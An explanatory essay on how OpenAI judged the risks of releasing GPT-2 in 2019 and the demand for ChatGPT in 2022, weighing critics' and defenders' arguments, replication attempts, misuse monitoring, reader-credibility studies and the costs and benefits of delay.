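# Why AI developers misjudge the effects of their own releases: GPT-2, ChatGPT and after

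## The two releases, and what it means to misjudge one

GPT-2 and ChatGPT are artificial intelligence systems that write text, both made by the American company OpenAI. The company announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the full system because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Nine months later, having found little misuse, it released the rest. In November 2022 OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web as a free trial version, with a modest announcement, and a million people signed up within five days. The two episodes suggest that the people who knew the technology best expected too much harm from GPT-2 and too little interest in ChatGPT. Researchers, journalists and OpenAI staff have explained this in several ways, and some deny that the company was wrong in one or both cases.

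Each system is built on a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which writes by making one prediction after another. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and engineers give a model's size by counting them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it or train it further, and the developer cannot recall them. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and let outsiders use the model through a web page or an API, which lets other people's programs use it. Publishing the weights and hosting the model both count as a release, meaning any step that makes a model available outside the company that built it. The weights of a hosted model can still leak. Stability AI began by offering hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The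 Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that other users had approved. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence or two, it continued in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), presented hand-picked samples and openly described the model's failures, which included repeating itself, changing the subject without reason and writing about fires burning under water. It took a few tries to get a good sample, though on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable.

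That day OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it. It held back the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it worried that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to talk. It called the decision an experiment, said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the matter again in six months.

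That post does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", by which many people remember GPT-2. The phrase was in the newspapers by the next day, when *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI, although OpenAI had written that it was unsure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later described a headline of this kind as overwrought and contrasted it with the company's own words about "malicious applications". The press had not invented the worry, since OpenAI's vice president of engineering, David Luan, had told *Wired* that someone with malicious intent might be able to generate "high quality fake news", a remark that the World Economic Forum (2019) repeated.

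The February post gave no schedule for publishing the rest. In a May update, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, with time in between to study what happens. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, counts the February model as the first stage.

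| Date (2019) | Parameters, early count | Parameters, later count | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes of the model |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | First version of the report, a model legal agreement for sharing models with researchers |
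| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output, updated report |

The two columns of sizes describe the same models. OpenAI explained in the notes accompanying the code that its original counts were wrong, so the models called 117M and 345M in early 2019 are the ones later called 124M and 355M.

By November other groups had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 offered less protection than it had in February. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan anyway, to give other developers a test case of a completed staged release. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), which dates the final stage to 5 November, still used the old "too dangerous" label in its title.

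### ChatGPT, 30 November 2022

ChatGPT was a language model adjusted for conversation. OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI tuned the model on them. The trainers then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second program that scored replies, and tuned ChatGPT to produce replies that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI had already used it on an earlier model, InstructGPT.

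OpenAI (2022) said it was releasing ChatGPT to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Use would be free "during the research preview", the company's label for an early public version offered to collect feedback. OpenAI invited users to report bad answers and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credit.

Much of the post described ChatGPT's faults. The model sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or nonsensical, and OpenAI warned that this would be hard to fix, partly because a model trained to be more cautious would also decline questions it could answer correctly. ChatGPT might refuse a question but answer it correctly after a slight rewording. It was wordy, overused certain phrases, and usually guessed what the user meant by an ambiguous request instead of asking. It would also sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, despite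 a filter that OpenAI expected to miss some unsafe content and flag some that was safe.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the launch in a few short posts, reproduced in Willison (2025). He told readers they could try talking with ChatGPT, predicted that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think", and called the system an early demo and "very much a research release". Inside the company, the phrase "low-key research preview" became a running joke that employees printed on laptop stickers, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). The announcement doesn't contain the word "low-key", so the slogan people remember again differs from the text OpenAI published, though by less than in 2019.

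OpenAI described ChatGPT as the latest step in its "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing systems one step at a time and learning from how people use them. OpenAI and Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about GPT-2 and later left the company, disagree about whether GPT-2's release was an early case of this policy. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the 2019 decision as a product of an older outlook, in which the company expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump and so treated current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Fortune (2025) reported Brundage's view that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared what it learned at each one. The sequence of releases from May onwards supports Brundage's account, though the February post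 alone is consistent with either.

### Five things a developer can get wrong

The statement that OpenAI "misjudged" a release does not specify what it misjudged, and there are at least five candidates.

Capability is what a model can do when someone tests it. OpenAI had a fair amount of evidence about GPT-2's capability, much of it from outside the company. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its news stories, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version and 6.07 for the 355M model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and got usable propaganda for all four ideologies. OpenAI's worry therefore had some basis, because GPT-2 could produce the kind of text the company feared.

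Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse, the deliberate harmful use of a model, by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign of anyone sharing malicious code. Most of these people understood little about machine learning, and by mid-May there were fewer of them. A developer can be right about capability and wrong about misuse, because misuse also requires someone with a motive and some skill who finds the model more useful than the tools they already have. Developers can also misjudge the kind of misuse as well as the amount. After two years of running its API, OpenAI concluded that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most".

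Uptake is how many people use a release, how soon and how often. It can change a lot while capability stays the same. OpenAI published the versions of GPT-2 as files for programmers. Then Adam King, from outside OpenAI, built TalktoTransformer, a website where anyone could type a sentence and see the model continue it. ChatGPT had a website from the first day, was free and answered in conversation.

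A release can also affect people who may never use the model, by changing schools, jobs and how far readers trust what they read. Solaiman and colleagues had such effects in mind when they wrote that the delay gave the public time to get used to trusting text a little less. In the ChatGPT announcement, OpenAI discussed its product's faults but made no prediction about society.

Timing matters to all of the other four, since a developer may foresee an effect correctly but be years out on the date. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was "not as immediate as we previously thought", a rare case of a developer correcting its own earlier judgement about timing. They also foresaw that somebody would eventually offer the public an easy tool for producing synthetic text in bulk. They considered this a substantial threat but said they could not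 tell when it would come. Delaying a release makes sense only given some view about timing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's GPT-2 decision as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, which assumes that the larger model would eventually become public.

### Forecasts, precautions and framing

A second confusion is over whether the supposed error was in a forecast, a precaution or the framing of a release. A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, and later events can count for or against it. A precaution is an action taken against a possible harm, and it can be sound even if the harm never comes. A household that buys fire insurance hasn't made a mistake just because it has no fire. The purchase would be a mistake only if fire was too unlikely, or the potential damage too small,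 to justify the premium. Framing is how a developer presents a release to the public, for example by calling it a "research preview" or, in the case of GPT-2, an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Such a label may reflect what the staff expect, but it may also have been chosen for other reasons, so it is weak evidence of a forecast.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a precaution. Its post explaining the decision contained few forecasts about misuse. OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" malicious applications, but gave no odds or dates. The quiet months that followed are therefore strong evidence against the newspapers' claim that the model was too dangerous for the public, but much weaker evidence against what OpenAI had published. They still count somewhat against OpenAI's judgment, because the later admission about timing shows that people there had privately expected trouble sooner than they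 found it.

With ChatGPT, the apparent mistake was in the framing. Neither the announcement nor Altman's posts estimated how many people would use it, and the closest thing to a forecast, Altman's line about language interfaces, turned out to be right. The evidence that OpenAI underestimated demand comes from what its employees later told reporters.

OpenAI therefore had to judge different things in the two cases. In 2019 it had to judge what ill-intentioned strangers would do with published weights that it could never take back. In 2022 it had to judge how popular a free product would be, when the product ran on its own computers and it could change or withdraw it at any time. A person could be too fearful of misuse in the first case and expect too little popularity in the second without being inconsistent.

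Less is also known about the outcomes of GPT-2's release than about those of ChatGPT's. OpenAI could count ChatGPT's users as they signed up, but a developer can't see who runs published weights on their own machines. Solaiman and colleagues warned that governments and sophisticated criminals could have been using GPT-2 without leaving any trace on the public forums OpenAI was watching.

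## The case that withholding GPT-2 was an overreaction

Within days of the February announcement, before anyone could have searched for misuse, many AI researchers decided that OpenAI was overreacting. Jeremy Howard of the research and teaching group fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, reported the day after the announcement that academics who worked on language software mostly disapproved (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, 2019). MIT Technology Review later recalled that some researchers had thought the decision a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Even if OpenAI did want publicity, GPT-2 could still have been dangerous.

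### A larger version of a known model

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most common complaint in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He could not see what OpenAI would achieve by withholding a model so close to everyone else's. He thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work, and would have expected something like it from any of tens of other laboratories within a month or two. Other researchers made the same point with jokes. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on interviews with AI researchers, quotes one who said "So it's dangerous now" after noting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8.

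That score was for perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

The critics were right that GPT-2 contained no new algorithm, and people who sympathised with OpenAI agreed. One of them was Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, who made the point in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. But the critics underrated the model's results. The previous best perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests how well a program predicts the last word of a passage from its wider context, was 99. GPT-2 scored 8.6 and humans score roughly 1 to 2, according to *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient. Lowe recalled searching his own dialogue program's output in late 2016 for a single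 sentence that sounded plausible in context, and he was shocked to read a whole news story by GPT-2 about English-speaking unicorns.

The critics' view that GPT-2 was nothing special because it was "just bigger" looks mistaken in hindsight, since making models bigger soon changed the whole field. In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was 117 times larger. Gwern Branwen's essay *Scaling hypothesis* describes GPT-3's writing as far more powerful than GPT-2's and complains that researchers took remarkably little interest in it. ChatGPT, from the same line of models, followed two and a half years later. Shevlane treats the GPT-2 episode as the symbolic start of the era of large language models.

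A model can be more capable than earlier ones without being dangerous, so a critic who was wrong about GPT-2's importance could still have been right that OpenAI should have published it. The Next Web conflated capability with the risk of misuse in February 2019, when it proposed a duller headline about OpenAI improving a text generator and added that this was "not sexy or scary, but neither is GPT-2". Lipton was more careful. He had considered fake text a real risk since 2015, when he trained a program to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, but he complained that GPT-2 added little to that risk.

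### People could already write fake text

Propagandists and spammers could already write lies themselves or pay other people to write them, and governments were hiring thousands of people to post slanted comments. The question was whether a text generator would add anything to what propagandists and spammers could do without it.

Lowe thought an automated system would let small groups run campaigns that previously required a large payroll, and would let governments enlarge the campaigns they already had. Size matters here because people are swayed by how many others around them seem to hold a view, even a silly one. But Lowe was describing a hypothetical program that could write unlimited text of human quality on a chosen theme, and he expressly set aside the question of whether GPT-2 was such a program. The critics had the stronger argument about GPT-2 itself, because someone usually had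 to generate several samples and pick a good one, which uses up much of the labour the machine is supposed to save. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues still found it difficult to get a steady supply of convincing template messages from a language model without a lot of human oversight.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, went further in an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Deceptive technologies, he argued, lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop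 has done society little harm because everyone has heard of it. Zhang expected the same of machine-written text, so he wanted as many people as possible to know about it.

The comparison is good up to a point. A reader who knows that fake text exists will be more suspicious, but still can't tell which texts are fake, and may stop believing true ones. The comparison also doesn't show that OpenAI had to publish the weights, since its announcement and samples had already told the public what the model could do. Zhang answered that few people outside the field read OpenAI's blog, and that artists and programmers with access to a model would build things that reach a much larger audience.

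He also argued that GPT-2 did not write well enough to be worth stealing, and he judged none of OpenAI's samples good enough for direct misuse. The unicorn story, for example, gives its animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He first said that the unselected samples had similar faults, but Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's developers, pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang then added a correction saying that the unselected output was much closer to the hand-picked stories than he had thought.

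Zhang was less opposed to OpenAI than the title of his letter suggests. He thought the company was right to worry about misuse, and would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

### The cost to research

Language researchers in 2019 expected to be able to download one another's models. Google had published BERT, the best-known language model of the time, less than six months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and other groups had already done a lot of work with it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the full GPT-2 to a few journalists but refused it to academics, who could have studied the risks and looked for remedies. EFF wanted OpenAI to give academic researchers the full model immediately. It also feared that other private laboratories, which already had commercial reasons to withhold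 their work, would conclude from OpenAI's example that secrecy was acceptable.

Zhang was concerned that other researchers could not check OpenAI's results. He did not doubt them, but he pointed out that if researchers take extraordinary results on trust, they have no defence against a less honest laboratory.

OpenAI addressed some of these complaints by giving Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin access to larger versions of the model. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard agreement would work for every partner. But four partners were very few for a whole research field. Other researchers had the technical paper, the small model and hundreds of unselected samples, so they could check some of OpenAI's claims but not the full model's abilities.

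This harm was real but temporary, since OpenAI published everything except the training data and training code within nine months. EFF's fear about the example that withholding GPT-2 would set is harder to assess. Some other laboratories held back models in 2019, and OpenAI provided GPT-3 through an API. But a company with a product to sell has good reason to keep its weights private even without concerns about fake news.

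### Warning of danger without an analysis

EFF objected to how OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2, but took no position on whether it should have withheld the model. OpenAI had published a bulleted list of general dangers, with nothing resembling a rigorous risk assessment. Without one, readers could not tell how advanced or frightening the model was, and newspapers ran headlines about a robot apocalypse.

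EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, waits for the company to fix it, and then tells the public. With fake news, there is no company to notify and no fix to wait for. In February, OpenAI had not set a date for publication either. EFF thought the delay would make matters worse, because powerful institutions would build their own versions while the public remained unaware of the risks.

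This criticism has held up best because it does not depend on what happened next. Even if criminals had started using GPT-2 the following week, OpenAI should still have told its readers who was likely to abuse the model and how much it would help them. The staff do not seem to have had a firm answer themselves. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that colleagues had discussed whether to worry about "deep fakes for text", and that most people, himself included, were "pretty confused".

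In OpenAI's defence, one of the people heavily involved in the decision was lead author on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how people might abuse such systems. Howard scolded other critics for not engaging with that work. OpenAI also published its analysis of likely abusers in August 2019, though this was six months after it had used the danger to justify withholding GPT-2.

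### Who rebuilt GPT-2

Withholding GPT-2 would not protect anyone for long if other people could soon build their own. Howard based his estimate of the cost on OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost around $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a computer to hold them for about $20,000.

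Howard thought the delay was useful in one respect, because it gave everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, and he did not want AI researchers to get into the habit of releasing dangerous tools without warning. But he considered a foreign government trying to influence an election the most likely abuser, and he thought a price of $100,000 would stop small organisations but not a government. It would also keep the model from people who might use it to recognise and answer such a campaign. He was sure that somebody would use the technology maliciously whether or not OpenAI published the model. On whether OpenAI should publish it, he ended with "Frankly, I don't know."

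Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, soon tested the claim, and described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Working mostly in April and May 2019, he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, and Google lent him the expensive hardware for free. He had never worked with that hardware or this kind of model. He announced that he would publish his 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

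On 13 June Leahy wrote that he would not publish it. He had talked to OpenAI's staff and to other researchers, and he still believed most of his original arguments. He changed his mind because he thought someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers should by then be used to respecting each other's requests for delay.

By then Leahy also knew that his copy was poor. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* he reported a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, against 8.6 for GPT-2, which was worse than the best model before GPT-2. He doubted that his copy could generate text as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February. Since he had used at least as much computing power as OpenAI, the difference came from details of the training, which he thought he knew how to fix. Even so, Howard's estimate had covered only the cost of the hardware and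 a margin for error, and Leahy's result shows how much replication also depended on knowing how to train the model.

More experienced teams had fewer problems. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of them had published a model of GPT-2's full size. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a similar model for generating and detecting fake news, and at first withheld its larger versions.

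Later that month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish one. They had no previous experience with language models. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted Grover's code, collected their own set of web pages linked from Reddit, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as the original on most tests. Google provided the computing, which was worth about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate before he doubled it. They had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about the details, without success. They published the weights because they thought that many other people could do the same work and that defenders needed large models to detect the output of other large models.

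AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown model as proof that a skilled abuser with enough computing power could have built a similar model. That seems right, although the students had help that a spammer might not get. Google gave them free hardware, and they used code that another laboratory had published while OpenAI was withholding GPT-2.

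The critics were right that others could rebuild GPT-2, but too confident that this made withholding it pointless. Lipton had expected an equivalent in a month or two, but none was public for about six months. Several groups had a copy during that time and kept it private, at least some of them because they had adopted OpenAI's cautious approach. OpenAI could not have counted on that restraint. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that before the announcement they did not know whether other laboratories would publish similar models, or how quickly, and that afterwards they could find out little about most replication attempts.

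### What OpenAI found when it looked for misuse

OpenAI sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. It watched public forums, consulted security experts and talked to officials in defence and intelligence. The table shows what Solaiman and colleagues reported about each tier.

| Possible abusers | What OpenAI thought they might do | What OpenAI found in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People with little skill or money, driven by ideology or curiosity | Crude abuse, such as goading a chatbot into offensive replies | Talk about misuse, but no sign of the ability or plans to carry it out |
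| People with moderate programming skills | Build tools for spam or fake news | Programs connecting GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, which had innocent uses too; "minimal immediate risk" of a complete malicious product |
| Skilled and well-funded groups, such as state-backed hackers | Pursue long-term campaigns | Very little that OpenAI could observe, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 |

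OpenAI believed that press coverage of its announcement had caused much of the early talk about misuse. There were a few explicit public plans to abuse the model and some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no one writing code for either. On this basis, it admitted in November that it had expected the threat from the lower tiers too soon. That comes close to conceding the critics' point about ordinary abusers.

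The blind spot OpenAI acknowledged came from treating public discussion as an early sign of what people were developing in private. That makes sense for amateurs, who go to forums for help and to show off, but much less for an intelligence agency or a fraud ring with its own programmers. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to tracking such groups and left that work to governments and specialist companies. It also could not reliably search the internet for GPT-2's writing, because its best detector was right about 95 per cent of the time, which OpenAI considered too inaccurate to rely on alone. The lack of evidence of misuse is therefore almost no guide to what states were doing, though it is useful for judging hobbyists.

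People mostly had the smaller versions of GPT-2 that spring, so the fact that OpenAI saw little sign of misuse was weak evidence about what would have happened if the full model had been public from February. The Brown model provides slightly better evidence. Anyone could download it for at least two months before OpenAI released its own, and OpenAI still reported in November that it had found no significant move towards misuse.

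By November the critics had a better argument than any they had made in February. Withholding the weights could stop only people who couldn't build or obtain a copy, and among those people, the ones OpenAI could observe weren't seriously trying to misuse the model. Capable groups could build their own. EleutherAI, a research group that Leahy later co-founded, applied this argument to publishing models in general in *Why release a large language model*. It guessed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would probably do more than 99 per cent of the damage, and called it futile to try to keep the technology from them. If damage really is that concentrated, delaying GPT-2 achieved very little. But OpenAI couldn't test that guess, because its monitoring could not detect the most dangerous actors.

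## The case that withholding GPT-2 was a sound precaution

People who defend OpenAI's decision can accept most of what its monitoring found in 2019. Their argument is about February of that year, when nobody knew what people would do with the full model and OpenAI had publicly admitted that it might be making a mistake. OpenAI could publish the withheld weights later if the danger turned out to be small, as it did, but it could not have taken them back after publishing them if the danger had turned out to be large.

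The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that hindsight has distorted the episode. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, although no one understood what the impact might be. The impact, thezvi writes, turned out to be nothing, and the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight". But thezvi is wrong to say that OpenAI tested the danger while it could still turn the model off. Each stage put another model's weights on the internet for good, so OpenAI could only decline to take the next step. It kept that option when it published the 774M model in August. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change the plan.

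A defence of the delay also needs a plausible harm. Nobody can recall published weights, but that is true of every model and, on its own, would rule out publishing any of them. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient, was most worried about astroturfing, or faking widespread public support. Fake comments backing a decision by the American communications regulator had been easy to expose because they all followed nearly the same template. GPT-2 could write any number of short comments, each worded differently, and the contradictions that critics found in its longer stories mattered less in such short texts.

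Zelikman accepted the critics' point that others would soon build their own copies. He valued the decision mainly because it made researchers argue about publication while the stakes were low. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, told him it was sad that tinkerers could not build things with GPT-2, but that the company had acted responsibly so far.

### Would readers believe it?

During the delay, OpenAI's partners tested some of the dangers that the company had only imagined in February. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest.

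In *Not Your Father's Bots*, a Foreign Affairs article available from Al Majalla, Kreps and McCain described an experiment that began with the 355M model, the largest then public. The researchers generated 20 continuations and kept the three that seemed most convincing. About 500 people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then read either one of these three stories or the real article. The real article seemed credible to 83 per cent of its readers, the best GPT-2 story to 72 per cent and the worst to 58 per cent. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible GPT-2 story was not statistically different.

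OpenAI's publications give two different figures for this experiment. The August post compares 72 per cent for the best of the three GPT-2 stories with 83 per cent for the real article, but attributes the 72 per cent only to "one cohort". Solaiman and colleagues give about 66 per cent for the 355M model, which is probably the average of all three stories. The August post can also mislead because it announced the release of the 774M model but took its figure from the 355M model.

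Kreps and McCain then tested the 774M and 1.5-billion-parameter models, using four hand-picked stories from each and about 100 readers per story. Around 75 per cent of readers found these stories credible, statistically similar to the share for the real Times article. One story from the 774M model scored higher than the Times article. But samples this small can easily miss a difference of several percentage points, so the result does not show that GPT-2 was as credible as the newspaper.

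| Source of the story | Hand-picked stories: readers who found them credible | Automated study: average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355M | about 66% | 6.07 |
| GPT-2, 774M | about 75% | 6.72 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | about 75% | 6.91 |
| New York Times article | 83% (first survey) | no score reported |

Kreps, McCain and Brundage published the full write-up a year later as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). Brundage worked for OpenAI at the time, and the company had provided early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, so the study was not a fully independent test of OpenAI's fears.

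Hand-picking made a big difference. The researchers looked for stories that stayed on topic and had few errors of grammar or fact. The methods appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* describes a rejected story that went from North Korea to a long paragraph about Easter cakes. Even so, the stories that people read contained some of the mistakes that the appendix lists as examples of obvious errors. One story describes a congressman as the chairman of a committee that does not exist, and another gives "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of the leader's father. Most readers in every group still found their story credible.

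Readers had some reason to trust the stories, since each one opened with a paragraph or two of real New York Times reporting. Kreps and McCain thought this was realistic because a propagandist would write the false opening and leave the rest to GPT-2. But the openings in their experiment were true, so they showed that people will accept machine-written text after a true opening, without showing that people will believe in an invented event.

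People can also believe a story without changing their opinions. In another experiment, Kreps and colleagues had 1,506 people read stories about a caravan of migrants heading for the United States, either from news outlets of the left, centre and right or from GPT-2. Readers' party loyalties affected which stories they believed, but reading GPT-2's text barely changed their views on policy. That is reassuring, though a real campaign would show people many stories over months.

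### Removing the human editor

It would be impractical for a spammer who wants thousands of articles to have a person read 20 drafts for every three usable ones. So for a study in October 2019, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and McCain and Kreps used a program to remove advertisements and other stray text, but no one picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the three ratings into one score.

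The full model's average was slightly higher than the 774M model's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between the 355M and 774M models was much larger. These results corrected the August version of OpenAI's report, which had described the 774M model as sometimes better than the full one. The full model was generally better, mainly because its best stories were better. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model.

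Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written it. One reader noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Others who spotted errors explained them away and called the story plausible.

This is the best example of the delay producing something useful. In February OpenAI could only guess how much more dangerous each larger model would be. By November it had evidence that the full model added little to the 774M one, which was already public, and that was a good reason to publish it. Unfortunately, OpenAI had published the 774M model two months before the study showed that this was the bigger step. In the same post, it said that the first credibility results "make us generally more cautious about releasing language models".

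### Extremist text and detection

The Middlebury researchers tested a more specialised kind of abuse. They collected writings from four ideologies: the manifestos of five white-supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist magazines and books, and Marxist-Leninist works by Mao, Lenin and others. They trained a separate copy of GPT-2 further on each collection (fine-tuning). They then prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", prompted it three more times, each time with the last sentence it had written, and joined the results into one text.

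Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and when the researchers used a computer to sort the texts by topic, the four ideologies formed clear clusters. In one lapse, the white-supremacist copy produced a passage calling for Christianity's power to be destroyed, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out its opponents' arguments to rebut them. The tests measured only whether the texts used the right words and topics. The Middlebury team had not yet asked any readers whether they found the propaganda convincing.

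Fine-tuning matters to the case for withholding GPT-2 because it requires the weights. A company that hosts a model can see what customers ask for and cut them off, but it can't stop someone from repeating the Middlebury experiment once it has published the weights.

Software that recognised machine-written text would have made GPT-2 safer to publish. OpenAI's first detector, which only counted words and pairs of words, was right 88 per cent of the time on the smallest model's unrestricted output and 74 per cent of the time on the largest model's. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI built its best detector by training another language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish machine-written text from human writing, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time on the largest model's output.

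OpenAI tested the detector on equal numbers of human and machine texts, but where machine texts are rare, even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many human ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines wrote 10,000 of a website's million posts. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on each kind would catch 9,500 machine posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it would wrongly flag 990 human posts on the same website.

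Fine-tuning also made detection harder. Grover detected far fewer of the Middlebury texts than of ordinary GPT-2 output. But it rarely misclassified human writing as machine-written, so the researchers thought that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred could justify suspicion of a particular group. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely more on how accounts behave, such as how fast they post and how many share an internet address. These clues work whether a person or a program writes the posts, which is one reason better fake text need not lead to much more successful abuse.

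### When a delay is worth its cost

All this evidence concerned how much harm GPT-2 could do and how well others could defend against it. To judge the delay itself, one also has to consider how likely serious misuse was and what the delay cost. Delay pays if

*chance of serious misuse × harm × share of the harm that delay averts > cost of delay.*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that criminals will seriously misuse its model if it publishes at once, causing $100 million in damage. A delay would avert 40 per cent of that damage, because websites would have time to prepare and some criminals would lose interest. It would also cost researchers and businesses $1 million in lost work. On average, the delay saves 0.05 × $100 million × 0.4 = $2 million, which is twice its cost, so the developer should wait.

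Suppose that 20 developers face the same choice and all of them wait, at a total cost of $20 million. On average, one of the 20 models would have attracted serious misuse, and the delay averts $40 million of the damage, so the policy is a success. But the other 19 developers have each spent $1 million and have no benefit to point to, and journalists can truthfully write that each of them raised an alarm and nothing happened. Even the twentieth developer may get little credit, because misuse of its model still causes $60 million of damage.

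The answer changes easily with the numbers. The table keeps the harm at $100 million and the cost at $1 million.

| Chance of serious misuse (invented) | Share of harm averted (invented) | Average saving | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | $2 million | Yes |
| 5% | 10% | $500,000 | No |
| 1% | 40% | $400,000 | No |

The defence of withholding GPT-2 is weakest on the share of harm averted, because skilled groups could build their own models. It is stronger on the downsides of delay, because the harm to research was mostly temporary.

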